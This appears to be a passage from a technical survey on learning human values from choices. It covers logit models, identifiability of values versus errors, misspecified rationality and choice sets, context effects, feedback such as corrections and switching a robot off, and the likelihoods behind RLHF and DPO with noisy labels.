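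The test works because a choice made within a given time implies a momentary gap of at least a certain size. If x leads at every time limit, gaps of at least any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average gap also favours x. In the snack example, the brownie choices are the fast ones. The brownie therefore leads at short time limits and the apple at long ones, so the test gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test always gives the right answer if the noise is symmetric, as in probit and logit, or if the choices come from a drift-diffusion model.

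Response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how complicated the options are. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person, and use only the order of the times. In simulations, their method learned as much from 61–83% of the data as a choice-only model did from all of it. However, a formula generated the simulated response times, so they were probably more regular than real ones.

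### Opposite values, same choices

So far, we have assumed that people tend to choose what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that must also infer whether this is true. They describe a person by a reward function, their equivalent of utility, and a *planner*, the rule that turns values into behaviour, including any mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour.

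Here are three descriptions of a woman who takes the brownie over the apple 88% of the time.

| What she values | How she chooses | Probability of the brownie |
|---|---|---|
| The brownie is 2 units better | Logit with β = 1 | 88% |
| The apple is 2 units better | Logit with β = −1, so she tends to pick what she likes less | 88% |
| Both are equally good | A habit of taking the brownie 88% of the time, whatever it is worth | 88% |

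The first two descriptions also give the same probabilities for every other choice set, because logit probabilities depend only on β times utility, and that product stays the same when both change sign. This is the scale problem again, except that multiplying the utilities by −1 instead of 2 reverses the ranking.

The third row shows why the problem is general. For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the person values, so every reward function can fit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more observations can't help. They show that a learner acting on a reward function chosen only because it fits the behaviour can't rule out a loss, measured by the person's true values, of at least half the largest possible.

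Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program for the mirror-image pair is about as short as one for the true pair, because it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Descriptions like the habit in the third row are among the shortest, because they need little more than a record of the behaviour.

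These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. The further claim that a realistic account of a person is longer than these empty ones is a conjecture. The paper's supporting example is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

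### Ways to tell values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or errors that it can't get from observation. Every likelihood in the earlier sections contains one. Requiring β to be positive rules out the mirror image, and making choice probabilities depend on utility rules out the pure habit. Learning values from choices may therefore still be possible, but part of the answer comes from the model.

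Cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake are harder. If someone eats a brownie every evening and regrets it every morning, a positive β doesn't settle whether the evening choice or the morning regret reflects their values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's irrationality and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. But these judgements also vary between cultures, and people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

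Another reply is to collect other kinds of data, such as response times. These can help identify the shape of the noise, but they can't rule out the mirror image, because they are also behaviour that a planner can account for. A person with the opposite preferences who deliberated in the same way and then took the option she liked less would make the same choices at the same speeds.

Tasks with a known right answer are more useful here. When psychologists ask people which of two sounds is louder, people answer correctly more often as the difference grows. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. We still have to assume that people choose snacks in the same way, but that assumption is much better supported than the assumption that they systematically pick what they dislike.

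### Overestimating how rational people are

A learner that assumes a positive β still needs a value for it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when that value is wrong. Simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and a hidden reward function gave each of the four colours a value. The learner received five pieces of feedback, such as routes the person took or choices between two routes, and then planned its own route. The experimenters used the hidden reward function to calculate the plan's *regret*, where 0 means the plan was as good as possible and 1 means it was no better than moving at random.

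They compared three learners. One assumed β = 1, another knew the true β, and the third estimated it from 20 calibration answers, in which the person pursued reward functions the learner already knew. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the learner that assumed this value did far worse than the other two, which did almost equally well. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, its underestimate did little harm.

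Overestimating β is dangerous because it makes the learner too confident in what it infers from a mistake. Suppose the apple is 1 unit better than the brownie, but the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the brownie is 1 unit better than the apple. The woman takes the brownie by mistake. If the learner assumes β = 0.5, it becomes 62% sure that she prefers the brownie. With β = 1 it becomes 73% sure, and with β = 5 it becomes 99.3% sure.

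Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward function after a mistake falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The true function can give a mistake a probability close to zero, but it gives a correct choice from n options a probability of at least 1/n at any β. This bound partly supports their claim that any β is safe if the person never errs. Their reason for the claim, that the true function is then always among the best fits, isn't quite right, because a reward function that puts the chosen option further ahead fits even better.

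When utilities have no fixed scale, a learner who assumes twice the true β can infer utilities half as large and still get the ranking right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a logit learner with the wrong β still recovers the right order. β mattered in the grid experiment because every candidate reward function had the same overall size, so the learner couldn't rescale. The learner also had only five pieces of feedback, too few for one mistake to average out.

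Ghosal and colleagues recommend using a low value of β when a good estimate isn't available. This is a disadvantage if the learner chooses its own questions. In one test, simulated people were very good at comparing routes (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrating them (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both chose worse questions because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

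### When the errors have a direction

The same study also simulated people who made systematic errors. Some undervalued later rewards, and others gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a route. When people had both biases, the average regret was 0.37 for the learner that assumed β = 1, 0.11 for the one that estimated β, and 0.05 for one that was given the exact biases. Estimating β helped because the learner then treated the biased choices as weak evidence, even though its model of the errors was still wrong.

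Calibrating β on known rewards didn't work for people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them, because the best-fitting β changed a lot from one reward function to another. With some strong biases, all the reward functions also fitted the behaviour about equally well. Lowering β can make the learner less confident, but it can't lead the learner to the right reward function.

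Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who demonstrated routes using controls that sometimes slipped. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was small, and the experimenters told participants which rewards to pursue. People choosing by their own values might make different mistakes.

Wrong assumptions about how people err can harm learning more than the errors themselves. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner given the correct model of people's irrationality did fairly well across many types of irrationality, and sometimes better than it did with rational people. Assuming logit errors for everyone reduced the learner's performance much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she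 can't see a better one further away, and the logit learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about how accurate the model needs to be. The discouraging result is that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost exactly right about every choice probability and still lead to a huge error in the inferred values. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

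If the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere as the values change, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most (2/c) times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities, where c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Roughly, the condition means that once an action has become less likely as one value rises, it can't become more likely again as that value keeps rising. Many biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

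*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred values. These results differ partly because they allow different kinds of error. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. A β that is wrong by a factor of ten can leave the ranking unchanged, while a wrongly assumed choice set can, in the extreme case described in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), push the learner towards the opposite of the true values.

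### Choices that depend on the other options

In all the likelihoods so far, an option's utility does not depend on the other options in the set. Psychologists have described three *context effects* that challenge this assumption.

- *Attraction*: adding an option that is similar to x but worse makes people more likely to choose x over y. If a shop adds a slower, heavier version of the fast laptop, more shoppers choose the fast laptop over the light one. The added option is called a decoy.
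- *Compromise*: adding an extreme option makes the one that is now in the middle more popular.
- *Similarity*: adding an option that resembles y takes more choices from y than from x, as with the red and blue buses.

Correlated noise can account for the similarity effect, but attraction is harder to explain. If the noise on each option doesn't depend on the set, adding a new option can never make an existing one more popular.

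*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson on the compromise effect. When people could choose a cheap, basic camera or a better, mid-priced one, they chose each about equally often. When a third, more expensive camera was added, about half chose the mid-priced one and a quarter chose each of the others. A random utility model could fit this only if everyone who chose the expensive camera would otherwise have chosen the cheap one.

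A learner that uses multinomial logit and sees only the set of three will make the same mistake as with the car and the two buses. It will predict that two thirds of people choose the mid-priced camera from the pair, when only half do. The false gap in utility is 2.8 times its standard error after 100 choices and 28 times after 10,000.

### Do context effects replicate?

The attraction effect is the most studied of the three, and the evidence is mixed. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin ran studies with 68 to 681 participants each and found no attraction effect in any of them. The decoy reduced the share of the option it resembled as often as it raised it. Some of these studies used pictures, such as a choice between an apple and an orange with a mouldy apple as the decoy. Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction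 Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 reliably succeeded. The effect was much weaker when the options were shown as pictures or described in words.

The effect sometimes reverses. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) showed 55 people sets of three gambles, with the possible winnings drawn as partly filled bars. A decoy made people less likely to choose the gamble it resembled. This reversal was weaker among people who compared the gambles one feature at a time.

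In the best recent test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) settled most of their analysis in advance and collected choices from 2,293 people about six products, including flats, cars and paper towels. They found a robust attraction effect overall, but its strength depended on the order of the options on the screen and on whether people saw numbers or bar charts. For walking shoes, people who chose one of the two main options took the one with a decoy 61.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the decoy had no effect. Figures from the earlier studies they cite range from 50.4% to 82%.

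The effect seems to be much smaller in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*. They looked at pairs of popular wines where one was cheaper and the other better rated. When one wine in the pair beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, shoppers' preference shifted towards it by about 1%. The size of the shift depended on how often the shopper bought wine. The records don't show what was on the shelf, so the researchers inferred each choice set from what other customers bought in the same shop that day. Errors in those sets could have hidden part of the effect.

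If people choose one of two equally good options 61.7% of the time, a logit learner infers a utility gap of 0.48/β between them. A one-point shift from an even split implies a gap of only 0.04/β. The first gap is large enough to mislead the learner about close options, but the second rarely matters. A learner that designs its own choice sets can also reduce the error by giving each option a decoy equally often and shuffling the order. The effect then favours each option about as often as it hurts it, so the systematic error becomes closer to random.

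Methods that choose sets to learn quickly may distort the choices they learn from. The previous section's procedure for finding better product designs shows each new design next to existing ones that it probably dominates. The existing designs could act as decoys and make the new one look better than it is.

### Letting utility depend on the set

The alternative is to put the context into the model. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019), by Pfannschmidt and colleagues, does this with two neural networks. One scores each option against the others in smaller groups, such as pairs, and averages the scores. The other summarises the whole set and then scores each option using that summary. Benavoli and colleagues leave context-dependent choices to future work, so their set likelihood doesn't cover them.

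Psychologists have built more specific models. Hasan and colleagues describe one in which the value of an option is a weighted sum of its comparisons with the others, with more weight on comparisons between similar options. The fast laptop easily beats a similar decoy, and that comparison gets a large weight, which produces the attraction effect. But Spektor and colleagues found that this model couldn't reproduce the reversed effect in their data, and it doesn't predict that screen layout matters.

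More flexible models also need more data, because under them a choice from one set is weaker evidence about choices from another. Even if a model predicts every context effect perfectly, the learner can't infer what the person values from its predictions alone. If she chooses the fast laptop when a decoy is present and the light one when it isn't, someone still has to decide which choice, if either, was a mistake.

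### Models with more psychology in them

Recent work tries to describe how people reach a decision as well as what they choose. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that people often use shortcuts. Some consider whether a patient has dependents but ignore how many, and some count how many features favour each patient.

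Their model therefore has two stages. The first applies a learned rule to each feature, and the rule might keep the number, ignore it or reduce it to yes or no. The second combines the results, for example with a logit formula. Suppose someone cares only whether a patient has dependents. A linear model fitted to her choices between patients with no dependents and patients with one would wrongly predict that she strongly favours a patient with four over a patient with one. A model with a yes-or-no rule would correctly predict that she has no preference between them.

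On real and simulated kidney decisions, the two-stage model predicted choices about as well as other models, or better, and people can read the rules it learns. However, it covers only choices between two options and assumes that their order doesn't matter. It also can't show whether people who ignore the number of dependents do so for moral reasons or to save effort.

Another problem arises when options differ in thousands of ways. Someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably cares about small classes, not alphabetical order, but a standard logit model treats both as possible reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to supply the common sense that the logit model lacks.

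The language model first suggests reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. It also judges which options score higher on each dimension. The learner models a person's choices mainly in terms of these dimensions. After each choice, it can show the person its inferences in plain words, and she can correct them.

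Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Focusing on the named dimensions improved predictions of choices the learner hadn't seen, and people's corrections improved them further. In direct comparisons, people also favored the resulting descriptions of their preferences.

The language model in effect supplies normative assumptions, learned from human writing about why people choose things. Such writing is probably a better source of assumptions than program length, but it favours reasons that sound sensible. If people often choose for reasons they wouldn't mention, such as a product's position on the screen, the learner may infer a sensible-sounding preference they don't have.

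A person's true values and their exact opposite predict the same choices under different assumptions about her errors, so better predictions can't tell the learner which values are hers. Her corrections can, because someone who keeps taking the brownie can say that she wishes she wouldn't. The learner must then assume that her statements reflect her values better than her choices do, and people can be wrong about themselves too.

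## Human feedback to an AI as a choice from a set

A person can give a learner evidence about her values without picking an item from a table. She might say that she wishes she wouldn't take the brownie, show a robot how to carry a cup, push its arm away from a laptop or hit its off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that a learner can treat all of these as noisy choices from a set, so the likelihoods for choices among snacks apply to them too.

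The choice set, A, contains everything the person could have done to give feedback at that moment. A *grounding function*, ψ, turns each option into a *trajectory*, the full sequence of a robot's positions and actions. The learner needs this step because the reward function, r, scores trajectories and can't score a push or a sentence directly. The probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c from A) = e^(βr(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(βr(ψ(c′))),

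where the sum runs over every option c′ in A. This is multinomial logit applied to the trajectories behind the options. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. They use the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit this assumption, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall gives a lower β.

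### Four kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Choice set | Chosen item | Rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories on a screen | The one she picks | The other one |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she shows | All the others |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the arm, including none | Her push | All other pushes |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | The robot stays where it is | The robot carries on with its plan |

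The person sees everything she rejects only when she makes a comparison. When she gives a demonstration, nobody lists the other possible demonstrations for her, and there are far too many to list. Jeon and colleagues call such a choice set *implicit*. The learner benefits because the person searches a vast set on its behalf, but it has to guess what was in the set and may guess wrong.

A push moves the robot's arm at only one moment, so the grounding function has to fill in the rest of the trajectory. It finds the path closest to the robot's original one that passes through the new position and keeps the same start and end. The choice set also affects what the learner can infer. Suppose a person pushes the arm 10 centimetres towards the table. If the alternatives were all the other pushes, her choice suggests that 10 centimetres was about right, since she could have pushed further. In a simpler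 version, the only alternative is the robot's original path, so the learner finds out that she prefers the arm lower, but not how much lower.

When a person switches a robot off, the learner infers that the robot's plan was probably worse than standing still. But she acted on what she expected the robot to do, which may differ from what it planned. If she stopped a robot arm because it seemed to be heading for her laptop, when it was actually about to turn away, the learner will record her as rejecting the planned trajectory, even though she never considered it.

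The framework also covers language. A person who tells a robot "Do not go into the water" could have told it to stand still instead. A learner that counts "Stand still" among the rejected instructions will infer that she wants the robot to move, even though standing still would obey the instruction she gave. The state of a room can also be evidence. If people have left a carpet pristine when they could have walked across it, a robot can infer that it should avoid the carpet too.

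### One demonstration, opposite conclusions

Suppose a woman shows a robot how to carry a tray across a room, along a route that crosses 2 metres of rug. She dislikes having the robot on the rug, but a chair blocks the only route that avoids it, and the only other open route crosses 4 metres of rug. All three routes are equally long.

The learner starts undecided between rewards of −1 and +1 per metre of rug, and assumes β = 1. Its conclusion depends on which routes it thinks she could have shown.

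| Metres of rug on the assumed routes | Probability of her route if she dislikes the rug | Probability if she likes it | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 (correct) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% sure she dislikes it |
| 2, 4 or 6 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 98% sure she dislikes it |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| 0 or 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 88% sure she likes it |

If the learner doesn't account for the chair, it counts a rug-free route as an option she rejected, which cancels the evidence from the 4-metre route. If it also leaves out the 4-metre route, it infers the opposite of the truth. The imaginary 6-metre route does no harm, because she would have rejected it anyway.

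### When the assumed choice set is wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper pack with extra peanuts will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

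If the person does something outside the assumed set, the learner can detect its mistake and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore concentrate on mistakes it can't detect. They classify these mistakes by whether the assumed set leaves out options the person had, adds options she lacked, or both. They also ask whether she could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined.

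In the experiments, simulated people demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava, and always chose the best route available to them. The learner inferred the rewards and planned its own route. The experimenters then compared this plan with that of a learner that knew the true choice set. *Regret* is the reward lost by assuming the wrong set, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2 points, so negative regret means the wrong set helped.

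| Mistake in the assumed set | Could she have chosen the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The pattern matches the rug example. Extra options do little harm if she would have rejected them anyway. They cause harm when the learner assumes she turned down something better than any option she really had. In the last row, her choice can be the worst option in the assumed set, which moves the learner's estimate directly away from her true values. In one case, both of her possible routes are long and cross a lot of lava, and the learner compares her choice only with shorter routes that cross less. It infers that she wants long routes and lava.

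The numbers are less certain than this explanation. Each row averages 24 pairs of choice sets with widely varying results, so none of the averages is two standard errors from zero, and a single case accounts for half of the 2.06. The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to the robot's performance. Freedman and colleagues also report that adding options tended to make the learner less confident, even when the best option was available to the person. In the rug example, though, adding the 6-metre route makes the learner more confident.

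An AI that learns from a person's choice may be wrong about which options the person had. "Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" proves that the average regret from this mistake is exactly zero if the person would choose the same option from the true set and the assumed set, and if each pairing of true and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse. The losses and gains then cancel, because swapping the two sets turns each loss into an equal gain. They don't cancel for a learner that always errs in the same direction, because the reverse mistakes never occur.

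Real people's habits can cause the harmful kind of mistake. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because she takes "goal" to mean where a route must end. The robot wrongly assumes that she also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and this produces a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, whereas *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends a small one. Its method compares a demonstration only with trajectories that the person could surely have produced, such as those from small changes to her control inputs. The small set seems safer when the person's skill is limited. A set that contains only options she really had rules out the two worst rows of the table, and leaving options out did little harm in the experiments. With a large set, a learner may infer from a clumsy driver's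 jerky route that she dislikes smooth ones.

### Many routes that are nearly the same

Even with the right choice set, softmax has trouble with near-copies, as in the example of the red and blue buses. The problem is worse for robots, because the possible trajectories form a continuum. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for it by dividing each trajectory's weight by its similarity to all the trajectories in the set:

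P(x) is proportional to e^(βr(x)) / S(x), where S(x) = Σ s(x, y).

The sum runs over every trajectory y, including x. The similarity s(x, y) is highest when x and y have the same features, and falls towards zero along a bell curve as their features differ more.

Suppose one route goes left around an obstacle, three almost identical routes go right, and all four are equally good. Softmax gives the left route a probability of 1/4. If we count similarity as 1 within the right-hand group and 0 between left and right, S is 1 for the left route and 3 for each of the others. The weights are then 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the left route's probability is 1/2. Unlike nested logit, this method doesn't require sorting the routes into groups.

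The width of the bell curve determines how similar two trajectories must be to count as near-copies. Bobu and colleagues choose the width that best fits the spread of the trajectories. As printed, their formula for the width includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which would shrink the width to zero and disable the correction, so they presumably leave that term out in practice.

An experiment tested the corrected model on 77 people recruited online. Forty of them could go left or right around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 had two additional right-hand routes to choose from. Softmax predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the corrected model predicts no change. In fact, 41% went left. This is good evidence against softmax, but with only 37 people in this group, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%.

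The correction also changes how much a learner infers from a demonstration. Without it, a route through open space counts as weak evidence. Such a route has many neighbours with almost the same reward, and they all add to the softmax denominator, so the demonstration has a low probability even under the true reward function. A route through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few neighbours and counts as strong evidence, although this difference has little to do with what the person wants.

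Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. No program can list every path an arm could take, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, the corrected model's estimates varied less from sample to sample than softmax's did when the samples had 100 paths or fewer. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so these tests don't show which model was more accurate.

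### Combining kinds of feedback

The learner can multiply the likelihoods of independent pieces of feedback, as it does for repeated snack choices, and each kind of feedback can have its own β. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest at first, and comparisons were more useful later for refining the estimate.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this order. A demonstration rejects many alternatives at once, and with only five pieces of feedback from an error-free person, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. But a demonstration reveals only which trajectory is best, while comparisons can also rank the others. Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more reward functions than demonstrations,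 corrections or emergency stops do.

Feedback from a single environment can leave some preferences undetermined, however much of it the learner gets. If every route through a room crosses the same amount of rug, no choice among them can reveal what the person thinks of rugs. Larian and colleagues' method therefore starts by selecting environments that differ in informative ways. On simulated grids, it produced reward functions that worked perfectly in layouts the learner had never seen, while the same amount of randomly selected feedback did not. However, the method needs a teacher who already knows the true reward function, so the results show how much good teaching could achieve but not how a learner could find such informative questions by itself.

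Simpler ways of combining feedback have had mixed results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, and trained a separate reward model on each. Averaging the six models' predictions worked as well as the best single model on one simulated running task, but no better than the average single model on a walking task. They averaged predictions instead of multiplying likelihoods, so these results don't test the rule Jeon and colleagues propose.

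Different kinds of feedback can also clarify each other. A push may change a car's speed, lane and distance from other cars at once, so the learner can't tell which of these mattered to the person. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with spoken remarks in one Bayesian update, and uses a language model to work out which features a remark is about.

The kind of feedback a person gives is itself a choice. Suppose she can either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off, and every possible correction would take it through lava. If she switches it off, a learner that takes into account that she could have corrected it will be more confident that she wants to avoid lava than one that ignores this. Jeon and colleagues model the choice between kinds of feedback with a second logit formula, which has its own β. In their simulations, modeling this choice helped when people chose sensibly.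 When people chose at random, a learner that treated the choice as informative did badly.

### Finding out what the person rejected

Demonstrations come without a list of rejected items, so programmers often invent some. Metz and colleagues trained their model to prefer each demonstration to random behaviour, which worked better than using other imperfect attempts at the task. But a model trained only to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour may not recognise behaviour that is only nearly right. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three leading reward models for robots, which had learned mostly from successes. All three gave overly high scores to behaviour that people would penalise, such as unsafe contact and shortcuts that only seemed to complete the task. Including even a modest number of real failures in the training data reduced the problem.

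Corrections are a source of real rejected items. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. They assume that each person preferred the corrected motion to the planned one, but not that it was the best possible, and they model these preferences with a probit likelihood. They also learn from the timing of corrections. If someone steps in after four seconds, Wang and Fitzgerald assume that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then, and treat each moment before the correction as preferable to the next.

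The way people corrected the robot was particularly useful for inferring their goal, while the timing of their interventions was better for predicting the next one. A model that used both did well at both tasks, even for people who were not in its training data. The timing pairs are more an assumption than a record of choices, though, because nobody asked these people to compare one moment with another.

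A person who interrupts a robot normally sees only the start of the motion she rejects. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a headset to show her the robot's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, drawn over her view of the room. If she dislikes the plan, she takes control. The robot keeps displaying a new plan every half second, and while she is in control the learner treats each one as rejected and pairs it with the motion that actually followed. When she lets go, the learner treats the latest plan as accepted.

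With five correction episodes per condition, the new approach had an average success rate of 70.3% on one type of robot controller, compared with 44.0% for an established method that also learns from human takeovers. On a second type, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. Both the preview and the training method were new, so these averages don't show how much each contributed. Some guesswork also remains, since a person may keep control because she is halfway through a movement, not because she dislikes the latest plan.

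People's corrections are often mistaken too. In an eight-person experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A method that assumes every correction is optimal, as *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) does, will therefore treat many mistakes as good advice. A low β allows for these mistakes, and β can vary between choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β for comparisons in which a cognitive bias has probably affected the person's judgement.

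Chatbot users also make corrections. Someone who replies "shorter, please" has seen the whole answer she is rejecting, but not the one she hopes to get. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats such replies as choices people make because they expect a better response, and assumes only that the next response is better on average. The learner first has to work out which messages are corrections, because a follow-up may just move on to the next part of the task.

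## Chosen and rejected responses in language model training

Most of the feedback that developers use to train language models comes from simpler choices, in which a labeller sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising, giving a reason and promising a new deadline, while the other suggests just saying that the student was busy. The labeller chooses the polite response and rejects the blunt one.

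### The same likelihood in two training methods

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) begins by training a reward model, a neural network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the usual training loss for that label is

−ln L(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

L is the logit formula with β = 1, which machine learning researchers usually call the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice, and minimising the total loss over all labels gives the utility function with the highest likelihood. If the polite response scores 2, the blunt one scores 1, and the labeller chooses the polite one, the model gives her choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If she had chosen the blunt response, the loss would be 1.31.

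RLHF then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability before this training. The training maximises the average reward minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_ref, which keeps the model from changing too much. (Most papers write β for κ, but here β is the rationality coefficient.) The solution is

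π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/κ).

This is the same multinomial logit with a default that describes a person for whom choosing carefully takes effort, but here the language model makes the choice.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = κ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The loss becomes

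−ln L(κ ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − κ ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The hidden utility of a response is now κ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Suppose κ = 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the polite response and halves that of the blunt one. The utility gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, so the predicted chance that the labeller picks the polite response is only 53%. For that chance to reach 73%, training would have to multiply the odds of polite to blunt by e^10, or about 22,000. With κ = 1, a factor of 2.7 would be enough.

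Both methods produce a single best-fitting function instead of a posterior. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores grows. In practice, other pairs counteract this growth, and developers stop training early.

### Flipped labels

Labellers sometimes pick the wrong response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that a fraction η of labels is flipped, with η below one half. If the gap in utility is g, the probability of the observed label is

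(1 − η) × L(g) + η × L(−g).

This is logit combined with a lapse rate of 2η.

If we know the flip rate η, we can correct for the flips. When a fraction q of labels favours a response, the fraction without flips would be (q − η)/(1 − 2η). With 20% flips, a response that gets 70% of the labels would have got 83% without them. The utility gap is then 1.61, whereas plain logit would give 0.85.

Most pairs have only one label, so a learner can't correct them one at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore put the flips into the loss:

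−ln((e^g + a)/(e^g + 1)), where a = η/(1 − η).

This is the negative logarithm of the flip likelihood, apart from a constant. Here g is the gap that DPO already computes. The new loss mainly changes the effect of labels that are very unlikely given the current gap. If the gap is 5 units in the opposite direction to the label, the plain logit loss has a gradient with respect to the gap that is 99% of its maximum size. With η = 20%, the new loss has a gradient only 2% of that maximum, because the label is probably a flip.

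Developers rarely know η, so Wang and colleagues treat a as a setting to tune. They prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that without flips the better response would always win. If instead 70% of labellers sincerely prefer one response and nobody makes a mistake, a learner that assumes 20% flips will infer that 83% prefer it. A learner that assumes 40% flips will push its estimate of the gap between the two responses towards infinity.

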